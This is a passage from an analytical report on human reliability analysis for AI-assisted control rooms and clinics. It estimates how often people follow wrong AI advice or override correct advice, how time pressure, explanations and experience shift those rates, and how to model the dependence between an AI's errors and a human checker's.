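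Their denominator is a bigger problem for an analyst, because the percentages are of all cases, including those with correct advice, and the studies did not state how often the advice was wrong. A rate of 8% means that wrong advice misled doctors 16% of the time if the advice was wrong in half of the cases, but 80% of the time if it was wrong in a tenth of them.

Goddard's own experiment shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Twenty-six general practitioners in Britain each prescribed for 20 scenarios, then saw computer advice and could change their answer. The advice was wrong in 156 of the 520 cases (30%). Doctors changed a correct prescription to a wrong one in 27 cases, which is 5% of all cases and 17% of those with wrong advice. In about half of the cases with wrong advice, the doctor's first answer was presumably already wrong, as it was in the experiment as a whole. That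 leaves about 79 cases in which the doctor started with a correct answer, and a rate of 34%. This last rate corresponds to *f*.

On the same assumption, the doctors' first answer was wrong in about 181 of the 364 cases with correct advice. They corrected 68 of these answers and left about 113 wrong, which is 31% of all cases with correct advice. The doctors made about four times as many errors by rejecting correct advice as by abandoning a correct answer for wrong advice. Few experiments report how often people override correct advice, although that rate is just as necessary for the event tree.

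### Computer readings of heart traces

Some experiments with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, do compare people's performance with and without a computer interpretation. In a 2003 study by Tsai, thirty physicians read ECGs both ways. Goddard counts 78 errors in 180 readings without the computer and 93 in 180 on the same material when the computer was wrong, so accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. Stein quotes the same percentages and says the researchers deliberately made the computer's output inaccurate.

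The fall in accuracy gives an *f* of only about 0.15 and could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two error rates runs from 0.96 to 1.48. Goddard pooled the study with three similar ones, two on ECGs and one in which nurses checked drug orders. Clinicians made errors in 54% of cases with wrong computer output and 42% without it, which gives an *f* of about 0.2. The pooled ratio of the error rates was 1.26, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.44.

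In one of the pooled studies, the result depends on which error the researcher counts. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 doctors in training a single ECG, with or without an erroneous computer reading. The erroneous reading had no significant effect on how they interpreted the ECG. But 30% of those who saw the reading recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, against 10% of the others. Counting wrong treatments gives an *f* of about 0.22, but an analyst who counted only misreadings might conclude that the aid did no harm. A PRA usually needs to count wrong treatments, because the action determines what happens next. Goddard's pool appears to count each of these doctors twice, which makes its interval narrower than it should be.

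Records from ordinary practice also show high rates of uncorrected errors. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 Swedish primary care patients whom ECG software had diagnosed with one of these heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong for 89 of them. Physicians left 36 of those errors (40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients received inappropriate anticoagulants as a result. In another study, cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. Neither figure has a comparison group of clinicians working without the software, so some of these clinicians might have made the same mistakes unaided.

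Machine-learning aids can mislead clinicians too. Stein describes a randomised study in 13 U.S. states in which clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from an AI model. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. *f* is therefore at least 0.11, because the formula divides the fall in accuracy by a number no greater than 1. At these rates, the AI would do more harm than good if it were wrong in more than about 20% to 28% of cases. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians also followed wrong advice from a chatbot.

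### The rates side by side

The table gives *f* where there is an unaided comparison, and for the students' commission errors, which cannot occur without an aid. A dash means no figure is available. The last column is an upper limit on wrong overrides because it also includes slips by people who meant to follow the advice.

| Participants and task | Advice error rate | Type of error | Failure with wrong or missing advice | Unaided failure | f | Failure despite correct advice |
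|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka: 80 students, monitoring | 6% missing | Omission | 41% | 3% | 0.39 | 6% |
| Same students | 6% wrong | Commission | 65% | – | 0.65 | 6% |
| Skitka: 144 students, alone or in pairs | – | Omission | 31% | – | – | – |
| Same students | – | Commission | 54% | – | 0.54 | – |
| Mosier and colleagues: pilots, false fire alert | One false alert | Commission | Nearly all | – | – | – |
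| Goddard: four pooled clinical studies | Wrong cases only | Commission | 54% | 42% | 0.20 | – |
| Southern and Arnsten: 105 doctors, treatment choice | One wrong reading | Commission | 30% | 10% | 0.22 | – |
| Goddard: 26 general practitioners, prescribing | 30% | Commission | About 67% | 50% | 0.34 | About 31% |
| Swedish study: primary care physicians | 9% of the diagnoses | Commission | 40% | – | – | – |

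### Why the rates are so far above HRA tables

Most of these rates are between 0.3 and 0.7, whereas SPAR-H starts from 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Part of the gap arises because the SPAR-H values apply before the analyst adjusts for bad conditions, while the experimental rates apply only when the advice has already failed. Multiplying the students' 65% by the 6% of events with wrong directives gives a rate of about 0.04 across all events. Table entries that also assume misleading information, such as the 0.3 in IDHEAS-ECA, are much closer to the experimental rates.

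Experimenters also choose hard cases, because easy ones would produce too few errors to measure. Clinicians in the pooled studies failed 42% of the time without computer output, far more often than trained operators following a familiar procedure do. The formula for *f* corrects for much of this difficulty.

Experiments also leave little room for recovery, because the trial ends once the participant answers. In a control room, a colleague or a later alarm may reveal the mistake. In the Swedish records, only a third of the uncorrected diagnoses led to inappropriate treatment. HRA methods usually account for recovery separately, so an analyst who lowers *f* to allow for recovery should not also apply a recovery factor.

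Laboratory conditions can also distort *f* itself. Students have less training than operators and nothing at stake. The aids in experiments also fail often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes a mammography experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Frequent errors may put people on their guard, and if so, the laboratory rate is too low to apply to a reliable aid. Stein similarly suggests that the worst failures of an aid that is right 95% of the time may come after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Time pressure and explanations can also change how much people rely on an aid.

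### A ratio or an absolute rate?

An analyst applying the pooled clinical studies to operators could use either the ratio of aided to unaided failures (1.26) or *f* as an absolute rate (0.2). The two give very different answers for easy tasks. If operators fail at a diagnosis 1% of the time without an aid, their estimated failure rate when the advice is wrong is 1.3% with the ratio, but 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 21%, with *f*.

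No single ratio of aided to unaided failures can apply to every task, even though a ratio would suit HEART and SPAR-H, which already multiply a nominal HEP by factors. If people fail 42% of the time unaided, an aid can multiply their failures by at most about 2.4. In the monitoring task, where people rarely missed an event unaided, the ratio was almost 14.

That task also allows a rough test. The clinical ratio, applied to the unaided rate of 3%, predicts that students would miss about 4% of the unannounced events, while an *f* of 0.2 predicts about 22%. They missed 41%. For the treatment decision after the single ECG, the ratio predicts 13% and *f* predicts 28%. The observed rate was 30%, but this study is part of the pool, so it is not an independent check. The absolute rate, *f*, comes closer both times, probably because people who accept the advice without checking it fail whether the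 case is easy or hard.

The analyst should therefore carry over *f* and combine it with the advice error rate and the unaided HEP for the task at hand. The value of *f* has to be a range, since it varied from about 0.15 to 0.65 in the experiments and was close to 1 for the false fire alert. The placeholder of 0.30 in the earlier event tree lies within that range, but SPAR-H's 0.005 for diagnosis with a good interface is far below it.

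Applying this range to a very reliable aid is still an extrapolation. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a participant would need about 6,000 trials to see as many wrong directives as each of Skitka's students saw in 100 trials.

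## Which conditions change how far people rely on advice, and by how much?

In experiments, the probability of following wrong advice has ranged from about 0.15 to nearly 1. To choose a value for a particular control room or clinic, an analyst has to know which performance-shaping factors (PSFs) change this probability, and by how much.

### The proposed factors

*Performance Shaping Factors*, a page in the 2026 online notes on AI in nuclear plants, proposes adding four factors: how reliable the AI is, how well calibrated the operator's trust is, how well the AI and operator communicate, and how specific the recommendation is. According to the page, no data exist to set their values. Explanations would fall under communication, but they have their own row in the table below because researchers have tested them separately. The table shows the likely direction of each effect, and experiments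 have confirmed only some of these directions.

| Factor | How an analyst could rate it | Following wrong advice | Wrong override | Evidence that could set a value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accuracy | Error rate on past cases of the same kind | More often as accuracy improves | Less often | The same task with aids of different accuracy |
| Trust calibration | Gap between how often operators think the aid is right and how often it is | More often with too much trust | More often with too little trust | Simulator sessions that record trust and responses to right and wrong advice |
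| Explanation quality | Whether operators can use explanations to find planted errors | Could go either way | Probably less often | Random assignment to advice with or without explanations |
| Communication | How specific the message is, and whether it comes before the operator's own judgment | More often if specific and early | Probably less often | The same advice in different wording or order |

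Most of these factors make one of the two errors more likely and the other less likely. Operators who trust an aid more will follow more of its wrong advice and reject less of its correct advice, so a single multiplier on the overall human error probability (HEP) cannot be right for both. The two errors therefore need to be quantified separately, as set out in the notes' page on *human reliability analysis*.

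Operators will become less likely both to follow wrong advice and to reject right advice only if they get better at telling the two apart. In a simulated Mars landing run by Srivastava and colleagues, participants who saw information about satellites, dust storms and the entry angle before they judged the trajectory made better decisions, both before and after the computer's advice. They were also better at recognising the situations in which the computer failed. However, they had no time limit, and an operator in an emergency may not have time to study such information first.

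Trust is easy to rate wrongly. Bye points out that engineers often use "trust" to mean how well a system performs, which Bye would rather call trustworthiness. A user can trust a system that gives wrong answers, or distrust one that is always right. An analyst who rated operators' trust from the aid's test results would therefore be rating advice accuracy twice.

### Better advice, followed more often

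The earlier event tree gave a total failure probability of 0.034, with 5% of the advice wrong and operators following 30% of the wrong advice. Suppose a new version of the aid is wrong only 1% of the time, but operators follow 60% of its wrong advice because they rarely see it fail. If they still wrongly override 2% of the correct advice, the total is 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.026.

The "multiplier for advice accuracy" then depends on the quantity to which the analyst applies it:

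| Quantity | Old version | New version | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice error rate | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Probability of following wrong advice | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Failures from following wrong advice | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.4 |
| All failures | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.76 |

The PRA needs the total failure probability, but multiplying by 0.76 gives the right total only for the average case. Suppose neither version of the aid has had much training on a particular accident, so both are wrong half the time. The failure probability was 0.16 with the old version and is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.31 with the new one, because operators carry over the trust they learned on ordinary cases to a case where the aid has not improved. Multiplying 0.16 by 0.76 would give 0.12, a decrease instead of an increase.

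On ordinary cases the new version is safer whatever operators do. Even if they followed all of its wrong advice, the total would be about 0.03. The analyst should therefore enter the advice error rate separately for each accident sequence, and use the aid's general record only to estimate how likely operators are to follow or override its advice.

The 60% is an assumption, because Stein gives no rate for how much less users check a reliable aid. The rate is hard to measure because people must sometimes receive wrong advice, and one computer in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment was always right. An experiment would need at least two imperfect aids, and many trials with the better one because it would rarely be wrong.

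### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Operators might notice when an algorithm's reasons are bad if they could see why it reached its conclusion. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested this in the randomised 13-state study that Stein describes. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

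Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Deliberately biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

The baseline lets us estimate *f*, the probability of following wrong advice. If every biased prediction was wrong, *f* was 0.113 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.15, without explanations and 0.091 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.12, with them. If some biased predictions were right by luck, both values were higher. The best estimate is therefore that explanations multiply *f* by about 0.8, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

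One of the models tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios that the model's explanation highlighted body fat as the basis for the diagnosis (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). Explanations are supposed to provide this kind of clue, yet many clinicians did not use it. Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

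Explanations may do more good before anyone uses the model on patients. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. One of its strong predictors turned out to be a visit from a priest, which would make its predictions less accurate wherever visiting customs differed. A reviewer can take time over such a finding. Removing the fault lowers the advice error rate, so the benefit belongs in that rate rather than in a multiplier on *f*.

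The form of the explanation also matters. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants were more accurate with explanations from generative AI than with no explanation or with LIME, a technique that marks which inputs contributed most to a prediction. The generated explanations also improved appropriate reliance (following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong). This result is better than the vignette study's, which is a reason not to use a single multiplier for all explanations.

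People do not always check an AI's explanation, even when it is easy to check. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), online participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of rules. The AI justified each recommendation with an intermediate symptom that participants could verify from the rules on the screen. Without time pressure, participants who saw the recommendation at the start still chose the AI's answer in 41% of cases where it was wrong or second-best.

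A related worry, with less evidence behind it, is that people are more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI appears confident. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a 2026 interview study, 17 of 22 participants raised the danger of AI that is wrong but appears certain. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes usually show, for example when they sound unsure, whereas an AI may give a wrong answer with a confidence that a junior doctor does not feel able to question. The interviews make it plausible that a confident display raises *f*, but they cannot show by how much, so analysts do not yet have a value for this effect. To estimate one, researchers would have to give people the same wrong advice with high and low stated confidence.

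### The operator's own confidence and experience

Researchers have better data on the confidence of the person receiving the advice. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of photos showed the same person. Participants answered first, then saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system and could change their answer. The system was right on 92.3% of trials, and the researchers told participants this.

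When the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer on 33% of the trials on which they had first marked their own answer as a guess, 15% of those marked "probably" and 7% of those marked "definitely". These percentages understate *f* because their denominators include some trials on which participants were already wrong. The fivefold difference does not show that confidence itself protects people, because participants were probably less sure about the harder pairs, and the difficulty of those pairs could have caused the extra switching.

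Professional experience has a smaller measured effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task with AI at least two weeks later. The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 (the expert kept the original estimate) to 1 (the expert adopted the AI's). Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four levels of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. An expert at the top level would score about 0.18 lower than one at the bottom. The average score was 0.51. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less.

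This result combines reliance on right and wrong advice. An experienced expert who relies less on the AI will reject more of both its good and bad advice, unless experience also helps the expert tell them apart. SPAR-H has a factor for experience and training, but in it greater experience can only lower the estimated probability of error.

People with the same experience differ in how far they rely on advice. Swaroop and colleagues used people's behavior in the first half of a session to predict who would follow a lot of wrong advice in the second half, but personality questionnaires predicted this only marginally. A short simulator test may therefore rate a crew better than a questionnaire.

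The proposed factors leave out accountability and training, both of which Stein mentions. In experiments, people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors, while having to comply with a procedure did not give the same protection. Training also helps, particularly when trainees experience deliberate failures of the automation rather than only being told that failures are possible. An analyst could rate both conditions from a plant's training records and procedures, but Stein gives no effect sizes for deriving multipliers.

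### Time pressure and workload

Time pressure can make people rely more on an aid for several reasons. They look at less of the evidence, and verifying a recommendation takes time they need for something else. If they have other tasks, they may not notice the gauge that contradicts the advice. Swaroop and colleagues add that people anchor on the first answer they see and, when time is short, stop adjusting away from it sooner.

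Swaroop and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure in two experiments. In the larger one, 316 participants spent 20 minutes solving puzzles about which medicine to give an alien, and half of them had timers on the screen. One timer counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, though participants could take longer. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, and a second-best or wrong one otherwise. Among participants who saw the recommendation at the start, the timers raised the share of bad recommendations they followed from 41% to 59%. Among those who had to answer before seeing the recommendation, the share rose from 36% to 44%, a marginal difference.

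In their other experiment, the same 159 participants worked with and without timers in alternating five-minute blocks. They followed 51% of bad recommendations without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be chance. Participants kept working fast after a timed block, so the untimed blocks were not a fair comparison. Operators might also keep working fast after a busy period, and an analyst who rated only the current task's time pressure would miss this.

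Hua and colleagues varied how long the photos stayed on the screen. When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell from the first answer to the second by 31% of its initial value with 10 seconds of viewing, 45% with 5 seconds and 44% with 2 seconds. These percentages correspond to *f*, with the first answer as the unaided comparison. The differences between them were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers also found no significant effect, possibly because the task was too easy.

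Rosbach and colleagues asked pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, with a 10-second countdown for half of them. Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown, but the number of correct judgments they abandoned for wrong advice was 19 out of 280 both with and without it. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. In the cases where wrong advice prevailed, the average error was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. In this sample, time pressure made these errors larger and no more frequent, but with so few cases the data are also compatible with a rate nearly twice as high under pressure. A probabilistic risk assessment usually counts only whether the operator crossed a limit, so it would show no effect here, although it might with a different limit.

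| Experiment | Pressure | Measure | Without or low | High | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, AI first | Timers, separate groups | Bad advice followed | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| Swaroop and colleagues, own answer first | Timers, separate groups | Bad advice followed | 0.36 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Swaroop and colleagues, AI first | Timers, same people | Bad advice followed | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
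| Hua and colleagues | 10 or 2 seconds of viewing | *f* | 0.31 | 0.44 | 1.4 |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10-second countdown | Correct judgments abandoned, as a share of all cases | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.0 |

The puzzle figures include bad answers that participants would have chosen without the AI. The timers also lowered unaided performance, so part of the rise from 41% to 59% may not be due to reliance.

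Time pressure does not always increase reliance. Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced reliance, and giving them less time to study the case had no consistent effect. Anchoring could explain why time pressure increases reliance in some experiments and reduces it in others. Under time pressure, people may stay with the answer they already have, which is the AI's if it came first and their own if they have already committed to one. If so, an analyst cannot choose even the direction of a time-pressure multiplier without knowing whether the interface shows the AI's recommendation before or after the operator answers.

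Pressure can also make people worse at both rejecting wrong advice and accepting correct advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, participants under time pressure kept fewer of their correct answers when the AI was wrong and corrected fewer of their own errors when it was right. Greater reliance on the AI cannot explain the second result, and the researchers attributed the drop in performance to rushing. Participants whose pay was at stake spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer on the advice, but their reliance was no more appropriate.

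Workload has had less attention than deadlines. Rosbach and colleagues note that most research links automation bias to multitasking, but it also appears in people with a single task, perhaps because the output is hard to verify. They conclude that the effect of such conditions depends on the task. To get a multiplier for workload, an analyst would have to test operators on their own tasks, with the aid failing at both low and high load.

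### Compared with the multipliers for unaided work

The ratios in the table run from 1.0 to 1.4, far below SPAR-H's multiplier of 10 for barely adequate time and HEART's maximum of 11 for a shortage of time. To get a factor of 1.4 from HEART, an analyst would have to judge that only about 4% of the full effect was present.

The probability of following wrong advice is already too high for such multipliers, since multiplying 0.41 by 10 gives 4.1 and a probability cannot exceed 1. SPAR-H's correction for high values, which strictly applies only with three or more negative factors, would give 0.87, still far above the observed 0.59. With the same correction, a multiplier of about 2 would reproduce the observed value.

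However, none of these experiments tests the factors of 10 and 11 fairly. The puzzle timers put little pressure on participants, who could ignore them. Among participants without AI, the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.51, so the shortfall from a perfect score also grew by a factor of only 1.4. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, high time pressure raised errors from 9.6% to 16.3%, a factor of 1.7, averaged over trials with and without an automated aid. A control-room crew with barely enough time to save the reactor is under much greater pressure. The data show only that the SPAR-H and HEART multipliers cannot be applied to *f*, not that they exaggerate the effect of time pressure on unaided work.

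### Counting time pressure twice

An analyst using SPAR-H or HEART would multiply the proposed factors with the existing ones, which assumes that each factor acts independently. Groth (2009) found dependencies among the factors in almost every set that HRA methods use, and found that few methods account for them. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analysis of Causal Relationships in Performance Shaping Factors* that more accurate estimates still require research on how the factors are related.

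Double counting is a greater risk when reliance is one of the factors, because time pressure acts partly through reliance. Suppose an analyst watches hurried operators in a simulator and finds that they follow 59% of wrong advice, while a calm crew follows 41%. The analyst rates the hurried operators' trust as excessive, with a multiplier of 1.44, and then applies another 1.44 for time pressure, which gives 0.41 × 1.44 × 1.44, or 0.85. This counts time pressure twice, because the 59% already included its effect.

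The puzzle experiment is direct evidence against multiplying the factors for separate conditions. Without time pressure, participants who got the AI's recommendation at the start of only some puzzles followed bad recommendations more often than those who always got one. With timers, this difference disappeared, apparently because time pressure had already raised reliance so far that the scarcity of recommendations had no further effect. Multiplying a factor for scarcity by one for time pressure would have overestimated the combined effect. One condition can also weaken the effect of another. In the pathology experiment, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*) found that time pressure raised reliance on the AI in general but weakened the experts' tendency to favour advice that agreed with their own mistaken estimates.

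Groth's remedy is to replace the separate multipliers with a causal model of the factors. A simple version for AI advice is to measure *f* at each level of time pressure and use that value directly, without applying another multiplier for time or trust. Time pressure would still affect the other probabilities in the tree, each through its own value.

In the earlier example, if time pressure raises *f* from 0.30 to 0.43 and leaves wrong overrides at 2%, the total rises from 0.034 to about 0.041. If it also raises the unaided HEP by the same factor, from 0.05 to 0.072, the aid prevents 44% of failures, compared with 32% before. This fits the experiments, in which the aid raised the average puzzle score by 0.11 without timers and by 0.23 with them. But the larger benefit depends on the rate of wrong overrides. If hurried operators also override correct advice 1.44 times as often, the total is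 0.049, and the aid again prevents only about a third of failures.

Asking operators for their own judgment before they see the advice could lower *f*, but it takes time. In the puzzles, it lowered the share of bad recommendations followed under pressure from 59% to 44% and added 14 seconds to the average time of 41 seconds. In IDHEAS-ECA, added time raises Pt, the probability of running out of time. For the earlier crew that needed 20 minutes on average and had exactly 30, Pt was about 0.023. If forming its own diagnosis first takes the crew another two minutes, Pt rises to about 0.055. With advice that is wrong 5% of the time, the lower *f* prevents failure in at most 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%, of cases, while the delay causes failure in about 3%. If the crew had an hour, the extra two minutes would barely raise Pt.

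## Does a human check multiply down the AI's failure probability?

If an AI misses 1 fault in 100 and the operator who checks it also misses 1 in 100, only 1 fault in 10,000 gets past both, provided their misses are independent. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, multiplies miss rates in this way for laboratory safety. A researcher who notices 80% of hazards and an AI that notices 60% would together miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. Radpour argues that an AI's errors should differ from human ones because an AI does not get tired or develop tunnel vision.

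Multiplying the two failure probabilities is correct only if the errors are independent, and they usually are not, because some cases are hard for both the AI and the operator. Suppose all the missed faults belong to a difficult tenth of the total, in which the AI and the operator each miss 1 in 10. Each then misses 1 in 100 overall. Even if neither sees the other's answer, they both miss the same fault in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, of cases, whereas multiplying their overall rates gives 1 in 10,000.

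The advice also changes what the operator looks for. An operator told that a sensor is faulty may stop looking for a leak. Radpour recognises that uncritical deference is dangerous, but expects AI errors to stay largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention when the AI only advises or audits. This is optimistic, because the students, pilots and doctors who followed wrong advice in experiments were using aids that only advised.

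The calculation also leaves out faults that the AI finds but the operator dismisses. If operators wrongly override 2% of correct advice, as in the earlier event tree, these dismissals add about 0.02 to the failure probability, roughly 200 times the 0.0001 from the multiplication.

### THERP's five levels of dependence

The NRC's 1980 draft of the THERP Handbook discusses almost the same calculation for a person who does a task and an equally reliable colleague who checks it. If their errors are independent, the probability that both fail is the square of one person's error probability, but the draft calls this situation "most unusual". The analyst instead chooses one of five levels of dependence. *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* (Hamza, 2024) gives the formulas, in which P is the checker's error probability without dependence. The table applies them to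 the example, with the AI as the first to fail and P = 0.01.

| Level | Probability that the check fails, given that the AI has failed | Value | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19P) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + P) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The choice of dependence level is a matter of judgment, and it changes the answer by a factor of 100. The three middle levels lie about 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from P to 1. The Handbook's developers chose these values because the results seemed believable. They had first tried 25%, 50% and 75%, but found the jump from zero to low dependence too large. The draft Handbook calls the values interim, says that anyone is unlikely to solve the problem fully, and tells analysts to use real data where they exist.

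THERP's developers made its dependence levels for successive human tasks, mainly those done by one person. The draft offers guidelines but no fixed rules for choosing between the middle levels. For example, dependence is higher when tasks are close in time and space, or when the people involved have similar status and training. These guidelines are hard to apply to an algorithm. Hamza suggests low dependence when a supervisor checks an operator in a newly formed crew, but high dependence when the operator checks the supervisor, because people avoid questioning their superiors. An operator who regards the AI as an authority may also avoid questioning it, but THERP has no rule for this.

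The result also depends on which failure the analyst puts first. Suppose the AI misses 1 fault in 1,000 and the operator misses 1 in 100. Under high dependence, the probability that both miss a fault is 0.0005 with the AI first, but 0.005 with the operator first. If the AI works without input from the operator, the larger figure is impossible because it exceeds the AI's own miss probability of 0.001.

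The formulas also never give a result below the simple product, because they allow only positive dependence, in which one failure makes another more likely. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) discusses negative dependence, in which an error makes a later success more likely. For example, an absurd recommendation might prompt the operator to check everything. The THERP developers left negative dependence out because they considered it rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a nuclear plant. As a result, a plant would get no credit for choosing an algorithm for its strength on exactly the cases that people miss.

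### Which level do the measurements support?

The formulas for the middle levels have the same form as the earlier one for wrong advice, *f* + (1 − *f*) × *e*, with P in place of *e* and *f* set to 0.05, 0.14 or 0.5. An analyst can therefore use a measured *f* instead of choosing a level. Most experiments gave values between about 0.15 and 0.65. In the example, the probability that both fail is then between 0.0016 and 0.0065, or from moderate to slightly above high dependence. This range is fourfold, while the range across the five levels is hundredfold. These estimates may still be too low, because they assume that the operator would miss only 1 in 100 of the faults that the AI misses.

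In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much human and AI errors overlap. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. For each question, they used the most common answer among three people. Without AI help, people were wrong on 37.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 34.7%. Other people answered with help from Sonnet, which offered up to three candidate answers with reasons.

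| | Human error rate when Sonnet was wrong | Both wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| If errors were independent | 37.5% | 13% |
| People without AI help | 63% | 22% |
| People with Sonnet's candidates | 79% | 28% |

Most of the excess over 13% was there before anyone saw advice, so it reflects questions that were hard for both people and Sonnet. The help hardly changed people's overall accuracy, because they did better on the questions Sonnet got right and worse on those it got wrong. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this loss of useful corrections. The conditional error rate lies 41% of the way from the basic rate to 1 without help and 67% of the way with it. THERP's "high dependence" level falls between the two, at halfway.

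Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and do not prove that the help caused the difference. The Sonnet model that produced the candidates also could not search the web, while the one used for comparison could do so on some questions.

In *Can You Trust What You See* (2026), a study of how well people and AI detect synthetic legal evidence, the overlap was somewhat smaller. Across 999 images, the correlation between human correctness and each AI model's correctness was 0.26 to 0.34. If two checkers fail equally often, this correlation equals the fraction in THERP's formulas, so two checkers who each miss 1 in 100 would both miss about 3 in 1,000. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41. With that value, Radpour's researcher and AI would together miss 16% of hazards, compared with 8% if their errors were independent, and the AI's benefit would shrink from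 12 percentage points to 4.

People made many errors in both studies, and nobody knows whether the correlation is as strong when the human and the AI each fail once in 100 cases. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) treats independence as plausible for easy cases, where human mistakes are rare and random. That may hold for routine control room work, but a PRA mostly covers unusual situations.

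A second AI would probably share more of the first AI's errors than a human checker would. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Adding a second operator helps less than it seems if both operators see the same advice. According to *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), flawed AI guidance can cause correlated errors across several operators. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and each of two operators follows 30% of its wrong advice. Each operator then follows wrong advice with probability 0.003, and treating their failures as independent gives a joint probability of 0.003 × 0.003 = 0.000009. But both receive the wrong advice at the same time, so even if they decide separately,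 the probability that both follow it is at least 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0009, which is 100 times higher.

### When an earlier action also matters

The operator's response to advice can also depend on what happened before the advice arrived. *SPAR-H*, another page in the 2026 notes on AI in nuclear plants, describes an error probability that is conditional on whether an earlier action was correct, whether the AI's recommendation was correct, and how the operator responded to it.

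Suppose an operator should have reopened a valve after maintenance and must later explain why a flow is low. If the valve is still closed, the AI is more likely to be wrong, because few of its training cases involved a closed valve. The operator believes the valve is open, so they are more likely to accept a wrong explanation that fits this belief and reject a correct one that contradicts it. The figures below are illustrative.

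| Earlier action | Advice | Probability of this advice | Probability that the operator then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve reopened | Right | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Valve reopened | Wrong | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Valve left closed | Right | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Valve left closed | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The operator fails with probability 0.034 if the valve is open and 0.44 if it is closed. An analyst could express this increase as a single dependence level between moderate and high, but that level would not show the AI's contribution. If a better AI gave wrong advice in only 10% of closed-valve cases, the 0.44 would fall to 0.26, and THERP's formulas would not show this. THERP also normally counts only the influence of the task immediately before. If the analyst treats the advice as that task, the last column no longer distinguishes 0.30 from 0.80.

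*SPAR-H* calls this a fundamental limitation. That is true of the five levels, but an event tree can hold all the values in the table, and the Handbook draft tells analysts to estimate conditional probabilities directly when an earlier task's influence is too strong to ignore. Finding those numbers is harder, because an experimenter would have to plant both the earlier error and the wrong advice.

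### Modelling the cause of the dependence

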